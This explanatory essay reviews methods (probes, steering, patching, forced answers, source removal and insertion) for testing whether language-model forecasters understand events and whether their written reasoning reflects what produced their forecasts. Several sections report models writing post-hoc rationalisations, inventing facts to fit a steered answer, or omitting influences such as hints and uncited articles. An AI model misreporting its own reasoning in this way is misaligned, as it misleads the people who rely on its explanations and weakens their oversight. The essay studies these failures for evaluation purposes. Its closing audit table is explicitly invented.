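To test whether the models used these beliefs, Sobotka and colleagues steered the models with the probes' weights. In poker, for example, they pushed a model towards believing that an opponent held a higher card, then compared its actions with the ones it took when the opponent really did. In the matrix games, where they treated 50% as chance, steering brought the model's choices closer to the target in about 70% of trials. The figure was only about 50% for gpt-oss in poker and near 50% in The Chameleon, where the steering direction came from the untrained comparison of words.

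They don't report a test with random directions, so it isn't clear that a meaningless push would score 50%. A push that made a model's choices more even, for instance, might bring them closer to the target more often than that. The 70% is therefore fairly weak evidence that the models use the decoded beliefs.

The researchers then calculated that the models would have had a higher expected payoff in about 95% of the matrix games if they had always chosen the best action given the decoded belief. Llama would have achieved 96% of the improvement possible with perfect knowledge of the opponent's strategy.

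The comparison used the probability that a model gave to each action, so a model that gave the better action a probability of 90% still counted as falling short. The 95% figure therefore doesn't mean that the models chose the worse action 95% of the time. A random player would do so only half the time, and the models did better than random. The size of the shortfall is more informative. Llama's play was 34% of the way from random to optimal.

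Some of that shortfall has nothing to do with beliefs about the opponent. In the example game printed in the paper, B earns more points than A whatever the opponent does (9.6 against 4.2 if the opponent chooses A, and 7.9 against 4.4 if it chooses B). The researchers drew the points at random, so in about half of the games one action should be better regardless of what the opponent does. A model that chooses the worse action in such a game has misread or ignored the table. A better test would use only games in which the best action depends on what the opponent will do.

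Llama also favored the letter A. When A was the best response to its decoded belief, Llama often gave A a probability above 90%, but when B was the best response, it gave B a much lower probability. It still favored A when the researchers listed B first.

Newer models did better, although the researchers could compare these models' actions only with their stated beliefs. In 8.5% of games with two actions and 28.1% of games with three, GPT-5.4 mini would have gained by following its stated beliefs. GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.6, which reasoned in writing before choosing, mostly lacked the preference for one letter.

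### Does the model hold the belief?

These results could mean that the models understand their opponents but choose poor actions, or that the probes computed beliefs that the models don't hold.

There is good evidence that the models choose actions poorly. When the researchers added the decoded belief to the prompt, the models' actions changed a lot, but their payoffs didn't consistently improve. In a comparison that didn't use a probe, the open models also failed to act on the beliefs they had stated themselves.

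But there is little evidence that the models use the decoded beliefs. Steering had little effect, and one result suggests that the opponent's type barely affected their choices. When the researchers included the table of points in every version of that experiment, Llama chose the best action 94% of the time in the version where its probe was worst at identifying the opponent's type. That was more often than in the easier versions. Sobotka and colleagues suggest that the models may have chosen their actions directly from the past moves and the table, without working out the opponent's type.

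The researchers call any accurate estimate that a linear probe can read an "internal belief", whether or not the model uses it, so they don't have to choose between the two explanations. They count not using the estimate as one way of failing to turn a belief into an action. They argue that the model can easily access such information because each part of a layer, like a linear probe, begins by taking weighted sums of the activations.

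That definition is consistent, but evaluating forecasts requires a stricter one. If understanding means predicting from an internal model, an estimate that never affects the predictions doesn't count as understanding. An evaluator could separate the two explanations by steering the language model and asking it both to predict the opponent's next move and to choose its own. If the prediction changes by the right amount but the choice doesn't, the model uses the estimate to predict but doesn't use it well when choosing a move. If neither changes, the probe may have found information the model doesn't use, or the steering may have failed.

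### Why steering can fail

A model's beliefs can lie along a curve rather than a straight line. Sarfati and colleagues gave Llama-3.2-1B lists of random numbers and examined how its activations changed with the numbers' average and spread. Lists with the same spread and averages from 300 to 700 produced activations along one curve, and lists with the same average and different spreads produced activations along another.

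The researchers then moved activations for an average of 300 in a straight line towards those for 700. By the time the model's predictions centred on 500, they were much too spread out. When the researchers followed the curve instead, the average changed but the spread stayed close to its original value.

A circle shows why this happens. Suppose the angle around the circle stands for the average and the distance from the centre stands for the spread. A straight line between two points on the circle passes through the inside, so moving along it changes the spread as well as the average.

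An evaluator who steers a forecasting model from "few infections" to "many" could also make it less certain. If the forecast then makes no sense, the evaluator might conclude that the model doesn't use the number of infections, when in fact the steering pushed the model into a state that no report would produce.

Following the curve avoids this, but the evaluator has to know its shape. Sarfati and colleagues could map it because they were able to generate lists with any average. Even so, a version of their method based on probe directions preserved the spread only for averages between about 300 and 500. They studied only numerical lists, and finding such a curve for the state of a labour dispute would be much harder.

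The direction a probe finds may also be the wrong one to steer along. *Predicting Future Behaviors in Reasoning Models Enables Better Steering* (2026) reports that the features that predict a model's later behaviour differ from those researchers usually use to steer it. And other mechanisms may compensate for the change, as in the networks Queloz and Beckmann cite.

A failed intervention is therefore weak evidence that the model doesn't use the information. The evidence is stronger if the same method works on information the model must be using. In the town example, the evaluator could first steer the number of infections so far and ask the model for that number. If the answer changes as intended, but steering the number of uninfected people in the same way leaves the forecast at 136, the model probably isn't using the number of uninfected people to make the forecast.

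### Planning a rhyme

Ma and Rui found that probes could often read a couplet's coming rhyme at the line break, and also tested whether the models used it. The probes failed on ordinary text, and this negative control made it less likely that the couplet result came from something activations always contain. The control isn't a perfect match, because a rhyme leaves fewer words to choose from. It also tests only what a probe can read, so it doesn't show that the models used the information at the line break.

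To test this, Ma and Rui used patching. In one example, they used two versions of a first line, one ending in "fright" and the other in "fear". They saved the activations from the "fear" version and inserted them while the model was completing the "fright" version. If the model used these activations, the second line should rhyme with "fear", and one such line ended in "appear". The table shows how often the rhyme changed when they replaced the activations in all layers at one position.

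| Model | Replaced at the last word of the first line | Replaced at the line break |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-32B | 76% | 1% |
| Llama-3.1-70B | 75% | 2% |
| Gemma-3-12B | 90% | 0% |
| Gemma-3-27B | 85% | 67% |

Probes could detect the rhyme at the line break in all four models, but only Gemma-3-27B used the information there. The others kept relying on the last word of the first line. In Gemma-3-27B, the information moved from that word to the line break partway through the network. Replacing activations at the last word changed the rhyme in the early layers but stopped doing so around layer 30, where replacing them at the line break began to change it.

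Ma and Rui traced most of this transfer to five attention heads. Replacing only what these heads carried from the last word to the line break changed the rhyme 57% of the time, compared with 63% for replacing everything at the line break in the best single layer. Doing the same with random sets of heads had no effect. In separate controls at the last word, inserting zeros or activations from a sentence about the weather almost never produced the other rhyme, so the rhyme changed because of what the inserted activations contained. The percentages are rough because the experiment used only five pairs of words, and the 95% interval for the 63% runs from 48% to 78%.

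An evaluator who had patched only the line break could have wrongly concluded that Qwen3-32B wasn't using the rhyme at all. An evaluator could make the same mistake with a forecast. If the evaluator replaces only the activations at the end of the report on the dockworkers, the model may still use the activations at the sentence that says the talks are continuing, so the evaluator should replace those too.

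*What's the plan?* (2026) reports evidence of planning in 23 open models, but according to Ma and Rui, most of them keep the rhyme information at the last word. Whether this counts as planning depends on the definition. Under Hanna and Ameisen's strict definition, the model must represent a later word, and that representation must both cause the model to write the word and shape the words leading up to it.

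One test used sentences such as "Someone who handles financial records is", which the model should continue with "an accountant". The model has to choose "an" before it writes "accountant". In Qwen3-14B, features for "accountant" were already active before the article. Turning off such features made the models less likely to write "an" in cases they had gotten right, and amplifying them fivefold made "an" more likely in cases they had gotten wrong. Amplifying random features didn't help. Changing the features made almost no difference when the correct article was "a", which the models tended to choose anyway.

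Even the larger Qwen3 models rarely planned this way in couplets. The best-known example of longer planning comes from Lindsey and colleagues' work on Claude 3.5 Haiku. After a first line about grabbing a carrot, the model wrote "His hunger was like a starving rabbit". When the researchers altered the model's features for "rabbit", both the final word and the words before it changed.

### From planned words to predicted events

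These experiments show that a language model can represent and use something that isn't in the text yet. A forecaster may well need that ability, but it isn't enough. Planning a rhyme is very weak evidence that a model tracks the causes of real events, because the model chooses the word that ends a line of verse but has no influence over whether dockworkers strike.

The story experiment by Jung and colleagues involves events, but the model invents those too. Their probes predicted the kind of event better than base rates for at least four events ahead. But beyond the next event, they didn't reliably beat predictors given only the text so far, so the longer-range signal may mostly reflect what the story had already set up. The strategic games are closer to real forecasting because the model doesn't control its opponents, but the evidence that models use the decoded beliefs was weak in those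 games.

A more direct test would patch the state of the dockworkers' talks and then ask about two different outcomes in separate sessions. Changing "continuing" to "failed" should raise the chance of a strike from 40% to 80% and lower the chance that the talks produce a deal from 50% to nearly zero. If the patch only pushed the model towards higher numbers, both forecasts would rise, and if it carried a planned answer of "80%", both would move towards 80%. If each forecast instead moves to its correct value, the activations probably carry the state of the talks, and the model uses it to forecast.

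## Checking whether the written reasoning produced the forecast

Most people who rely on a forecast can't change a model's activations and see only the forecast and the reasoning the model wrote before it. For the dockworkers, that reasoning might be, "The talks have an even chance of failing, and members would probably then vote to strike, so I estimate 40%." A forecaster who understood the dispute could write this. But a model could also arrive at 40% because about that share of strike questions resolve yes, and then write an argument to support it.

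*FaithCoT-Bench* (Shen, Wang and colleagues, 2025) uses the term post-hoc reasoning for steps that justify an answer the model had already settled on. Cox, Kianersi and Garriga-Alonso (2026) showed in *Post-Hoc Reasoning in Chain of Thought* that models can do this. The researchers asked five small models questions such as whether a sentence about sport was plausible. A probe on the activations just before the reasoning began could usually predict the final answer. When the researchers steered a model towards the opposite answer, the model often invented facts to support that answer. One model wrote that Lionel Messi is a basketball player. *Therefore I am. I Think* (Esakkiraja, Akhiyarov and colleagues, 2026) reports similar rationalising in reasoning models deciding whether to use a tool.

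These experiments show that a model can write reasons to fit an answer, but not how often it does so when nobody is steering it. *How Does Unfaithful Reasoning Emerge from Autoregressive Training?* (2026) points out that a consistent chain of steps looks the same whether the model followed it or added it afterwards, so careful reading can't show which happened. Forecasting is especially hard to check because, as Li and colleagues note, it has no single correct line of reasoning to compare with, and a model that remembers the outcome can still write clean reasoning for it.

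Faithfulness is the degree to which written reasoning reflects what determined the answer. *The Probabilities Also Matter* (2024) separates the question of whether the reasoning reports the real influences on the answer from the question of whether the answer depends on the model having written the reasoning. An evaluator can test the first by removing a source or inserting one, and the second by making the model answer without writing the reasoning first. Sarfati, Tiwari and colleagues (2026), in *What LLM Forecasters Know but Don't Say*, ran all three tests on models built for forecasting.

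### Removing a source

The models were two versions of Eternis-Forecaster, with 8 and 32 billion parameters. Each prompt contains a question with a short answer, such as which court will hold a rapper's first hearing, and usually five news articles. The model writes its reasoning, an answer and the probability that this answer is right. The removal test used the smaller model:

1. Run the original prompt three times and average the stated probabilities.
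2. Remove one article, run the prompt three more times and average again.
3. Measure how similar the reasoning is before and after the removal.
4. Compare this with how similar the three original runs are to each other, since the wording varies from run to run anyway.

Repeating this for each article in 354 questions gave 1,303 pairs. In 460 of them, the stated probability moved by more than five percentage points. In 107 of those (23%), the reasoning changed no more than it did between runs of the same prompt. Across all the pairs, larger changes in probability were only weakly associated with larger changes in the reasoning (rank correlation 0.215).

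The 107 cases look like hidden influence, but the measure of similarity is crude. It averages the overlap in words and in sequences of characters, so changing "likely" to "unlikely" barely affects it, while rewording the same argument affects it a lot. A person reading the cases might find that the argument had changed in some of them.

Some of the movements in probability may also be noise. If stated probabilities varied between identical runs with a standard deviation of five points, about 22% of pairs would pass the five-point threshold by chance, and 35% actually passed. Sarfati and colleagues planned to check the movements against ordinary variation but don't report a result. The test can also miss real effects. If removing an article changes the model's answer from one court to another, but the model is 60% confident in both, the test records no movement.

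*Walk the Talk?* (2025) compares explanations with answers more directly. For each factor in a question, the evaluator measures how much changing it affects the answer, then counts how often the model's explanations cite it. Faithful explanations cite factors with large effects more often than factors with small ones.

### Inserting a false source

For the second test, Claude Sonnet 4 wrote a misleading article for each of 489 questions and judged whether the forecaster's reasoning mentioned it.

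| | Reasoning mentions the article | Reasoning doesn't mention it |
|---|---|---|
| Forecast follows the article | 81.2% | 2.5% |
| Forecast resists the article | 14.7% | 1.6% |

The model was easy to mislead, but its written reasoning usually cited the article that misled it. The table slightly overstates how often this happened, because it counts a question as "mentioned" if any of three runs cited the article. Among individual runs that followed the article, 3.8% didn't cite it. The figure in the removal test was 23%, but the two aren't comparable because the tests measured the reasoning differently.

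Newer and larger models behave similarly. In *One Fabrication Is Enough*, Zhang and Stadie (2026) gave five models, including GPT-5.6 and Claude Sonnet 5, an invented news report among four real articles. Depending on the model, the report reversed 75% to 97% of the earlier share forecasts that it contradicted. The study also included two controls that any evaluator should copy. Running the original prompt again reversed 17% of such forecasts. Putting a genuine article in the same position changed 22% of decisions, while the invented one changed 64%. In *The Corroboration Illusion*, Lu (2026) used a neutral article as a control in a similar test of smaller models.

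Relying on a false report isn't a failure of understanding. Someone who wrongly believed that a court had banned the dockworkers' strike would also lower their forecast, and a model has no way to check events after its knowledge cutoff. When Zhang and Stadie showed four models each article separately, the models classified 98% of the invented articles as fabricated, but also 46% of the genuine ones.

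Citing a source in a rationale doesn't show that the source made a difference to the decision. According to a model that read the rationales, a simple one-search system gave the invented event as its reason in 95% of its forecasts and questioned it in only 6%. The event changed the decision in only 60% of cases, so in at least 35% the system gave the event as its reason but would have made the same decision without it.

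In another experiment, Zhang and Stadie inserted two invented articles that pointed in opposite directions. The models mentioned the conflict in their rationales, but they forecast a larger price movement than they had with neither article, rather than a more cautious one.

### Forcing an answer without reasoning

An evaluator can test whether the forecast depends on the written reasoning by starting the model's reply with an empty reasoning section and the first words of the answer, so that the model has to answer immediately. Asking for only the answer is a weaker test because the model may reason anyway. *Spontaneous reasoning reorders language models' gains from chain-of-thought* (2026) uses both methods and keeps them separate.

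Sarfati and colleagues ran the larger forecaster ten times with reasoning and ten times forced to answer without it. The forced answer matched the model's usual answer after reasoning on 67% of the test questions, and on 64% and 56% of the questions in two sets from Al Jazeera news. Reasoning improved accuracy on the test questions by only 1.9 percentage points, and the model's stated confidence was nearly the same either way. When the forced answer was wrong, reasoning corrected it 4% of the time and led to the same wrong answer 72% of the time.

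Most of these forecasts therefore seem to have been largely settled before the model wrote anything. The 67% may understate this, because two batches of reasoned answers wouldn't always agree either. In the smaller model, between 30% and 66% of a question's runs gave the most common answer, depending on how much randomness the researchers allowed. An evaluator should measure how often two reasoned batches agree and treat that as the highest agreement to expect.

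If a model gives the same answer when its reasoning is cut short, the full reasoning may still have produced the original answer, since a model could reach the same answer by two routes. A changed answer is also ambiguous. *CRoS* (2026) warns that cutting reasoning short removes the information written in it, so the answer may change because the model no longer has that information.

A forecast that the model settles on early may still come from understanding. The model could work out the state of the talks as it processes the articles through dozens of layers, before it writes a word, much as Claude 3.5 Haiku seems to have inferred preeclampsia from a list of symptoms. The forced answer shows that the model didn't need the written steps, but it doesn't show what the model did instead. To find out, an evaluator can change the causes in the question and force an answer each time. If the forced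 forecast falls from 40% to about 1% when the evaluator adds a court ban on the strike, the model has taken account of the ban without writing about it.

*Measuring AI Reasoning* (2026) notes that reasoning can also be incorrect even when it reflects what the model relied on. A model that writes "40% of such disputes end in a strike, so I say 40%" may be accurately describing how it reached its forecast, but it is only reporting a base rate.

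### Reading the forecaster's confidence

Sarfati and colleagues also trained probes to predict, from the smaller model's activations, whether its answer would be right. They tested their main probe on 3,020 forecasts and compared it with the probability the model stated.

| | Probe | Stated probability |
|---|---|---|
| Calibration error (lower is better) | 0.044 | 0.093 |
| Discrimination (AUC, higher is better) | 0.756 | 0.758 |

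The model was overconfident. Answers to which it assigned about a 93% chance of being right were right only 70% of the time. The probe's probabilities were more accurate, but the probe was no better than the model at separating right answers from wrong ones.

That makes the result less impressive. The probe had learned from thousands of outcomes, whereas nobody had used outcomes to correct the stated probabilities. A table that turns "93%" into 70% might have done as well. When the researchers made such a correction in a separate experiment on mathematics problems, the corrected probabilities had a calibration error of 0.125, against 0.143 for the probe. The result for another model, GLM-4.5-Air, is stronger because the probe also had better discrimination, with an AUC of 0.783 against 0.691, so the activations contained information that the stated probability didn't convey.

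The researchers then used a second probe as a "lie detector", recording how much its estimate moved when they removed or inserted an article. Over 1,792 cases, this movement had a rank correlation of 0.565 with the change in the stated probability, and the two moved in the same direction 84% of the time. Even in the 107 cases where the reasoning hadn't changed, the direction matched 78.5% of the time.

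Calling the probe a "lie detector" overstates what it can do. The probe and the stated probability both estimate the chance that the answer is right, so they should move together. Text similarity measures something different, so comparing its lower correlation of 0.215 with the probe's is unfair. The probe also can't identify what the reasoning left out. To see the probe's estimate change, an evaluator has to run the prompt with and without the article, and those two runs already show whether the forecast changed.

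The authors work for Goodfire, which builds tools for reading activations, and Eternis, which built the forecaster. Goodfire's AI research platform ran the experiments, with human feedback and review. None of this makes the results wrong, but independent researchers should repeat the experiments, preferably on larger models.

### Larger models and harder questions

Whether written reasoning matters seems to depend on how hard the question is. In *Reasoning Theater*, Boppana, Ma and colleagues (2026) studied two much larger reasoning models, DeepSeek-R1 (671 billion parameters) and GPT-OSS (120 billion). They stopped the reasoning at many points and tried to predict the final answer by using a probe, by forcing the model to answer, and by having another model read the text so far.

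On questions that mostly test recall, the probe could often predict the answer long before it appeared in the text. In one case, DeepSeek-R1 went through all four options three times while the probe's confidence in one of them stayed above 90%. On graduate-level science questions, the probe and the reader improved together. The researchers scored the difference between their rates of improvement, with zero meaning that they improved at the same rate. For DeepSeek-R1, the score was 0.417 on the recall questions and 0.012 on the science questions. For GPT-OSS, it was 0.435 and 0.227, so even on hard questions it wrote some of its reasoning after it had reached an answer.

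This study also comes from Goodfire and shares authors with the forecasting study, but other groups have found the same pattern. In Cox and colleagues' experiments, the probes were worst at predicting answers in advance on logical deduction, where reasoning generally helped most. Jia and Mu (2026), in *From Decorative to Load-Bearing*, put an error into one step of a model's reasoning and made the model continue from there. With Gemma-2-9B, this led to a wrong answer 3.9% of the time on school mathematics, 22.3% on general knowledge and 40.9% on hard reasoning problems. The researchers inserted different kinds of errors into the school problems than into the other two sets, but when they used only numerical errors, these still caused wrong answers 16 times as often in difficult arithmetic as in school mathematics.

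So evaluators should not apply the 67% from the forecasting study to every forecast. A model may judge at once which court will hold a hearing, but it probably needs written steps to calculate an epidemic's course day by day. Evaluators should run the forced-answer test separately on questions that need calculation.

### Measures that disagree

Another common test adds a hint to a multiple-choice question, such as a remark that a professor favours option B. If the model switches to B, its reasoning should acknowledge the hint. Young (2026), in *Lie to Me*, ran this test on 12 open reasoning models with between 7 and 685 billion parameters. Acknowledgment rates ranged from 39.7% to 89.9% across the models, and a model's family and training mattered more than its size. In a keyword count, about 87.5% of the reasoning but only 28.6% of the final answers acknowledged the hint. People who see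 only the short rationale attached to a forecast may therefore miss influences that the full reasoning mentions.

Such percentages depend heavily on the judge. In *Measuring Faithfulness Depends on How You Measure* (Young, 2026), three automatic judges assessed the same 10,276 cases and rated 74.4%, 82.6% and 69.7% of them faithful. One judge ranked Qwen3.5-27B first and another ranked it seventh. The more lenient judges accepted a mention of the hint, while the strictest required the model to present the hint as a reason for its answer.

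Zaman and Srivastava (2025), in *Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?*, argue that not every omission is unfaithful, because written reasoning is much shorter than the computation behind it and has to leave things out. When they sampled 16 explanations from one small model, the chance that at least one would mention a professor's hint was nearly 90%. But the model hardly ever mentioned hints hidden in the question's formatting, however many explanations they sampled. The distinction between incomplete and unfaithful reasoning is sensible, but it does little to help someone who reads only one explanation.

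Other measures disagree just as much. In *When Do Explanations Help In-Context Learning?* (2026), two measures gave opposite results on about 48% of the items in one dataset. *Faithfulness as Information Flow* (2026) tested several measures on two models whose order was known from another test, and one measure reversed it.

*Navigating Disagreement Among Criteria for Evaluating Explanation Faithfulness* (Shanklin, Němeček and Biega, 2026) explains how this can happen. The paper is about explanations that pick out the important parts of an input, but the logic also applies to cited sources. One criterion is whether the selected parts are enough to produce the answer, and another is whether the answer changes without them. Suppose two articles report that the dockworkers' talks have failed and the model cites only one. The citation meets the first criterion because that article is enough to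 support the forecast, but it fails the second because the other article would still support the forecast if the cited one were removed.

The right criterion depends on the purpose. If a particular article may be false, it is useful to know whether the forecast changes without it, but testing whether the model relies on the fact itself requires removing both articles.

Accuracy can't replace any of these measures. In Shen and colleagues' data, people judged the reasoning unfaithful in 185 of 790 correct answers and faithful in 189 of 393 wrong ones. These judgments are uncertain because people made them by reading the text. *Reasoning in Two Dimensions* (Liu, Zhang and Lei, 2026) measured how much each step depended on earlier ones and also found only a weak or inconsistent link between unfaithfulness and wrong answers. *Chain-of-Thought Is Not Explainability* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026)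 recommends using written reasoning for communication and monitoring, but not treating it as an explanation without further checks.

### An audit of one forecast

Suppose a model gives the dockworkers a 40% chance of striking by June 30. Its prompt contains two articles on the pay talks and one on past strikes at the port. Its reasoning covers the talks and the likely vote but never mentions the past strikes. The evaluator runs each version of the prompt ten times and averages the forecasts. Single-run forecasts have a standard deviation of four points, so the difference between two averages has a standard error of about 1.8 points. Changes of less than four points could easily be noise. All the results below are invented.

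| Change to the prompt | Average forecast | What the reasoning cites |
|---|---|---|
| None | 40% | The talks, in all ten runs |
| Add a neutral article about new cranes | 41% | The talks |
| Remove both articles on the talks | 39% | The union's likely demands |
| Remove the article on past strikes | 22% | The talks, as before |
| Add a report that a court has banned strikes until August | 2% | The ban |
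| Force an answer, original prompt | 39% | No reasoning |
| Force an answer, with the court's ban | 3% | No reasoning |

The written reasoning bases the forecast on the talks, but removing them has no clear effect. The article on past strikes moves the forecast by 18 points, yet the model never cites it. The forced answers are almost the same as the reasoned ones, so the written argument probably didn't produce the forecast. The model responds correctly to the ban even without written reasoning, so it isn't simply repeating the port's record.

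To check whether the model can use the state of the talks at all, the evaluator adds a version of the prompt in which the talks have failed. This should raise the forecast to 80%. The model writes that a strike is now much more likely, but its average forecast is 43%. Someone using this model could reasonably trust it to adjust its forecast for a court order, but should not rely on it to do so for the negotiations, even when it describes them well.
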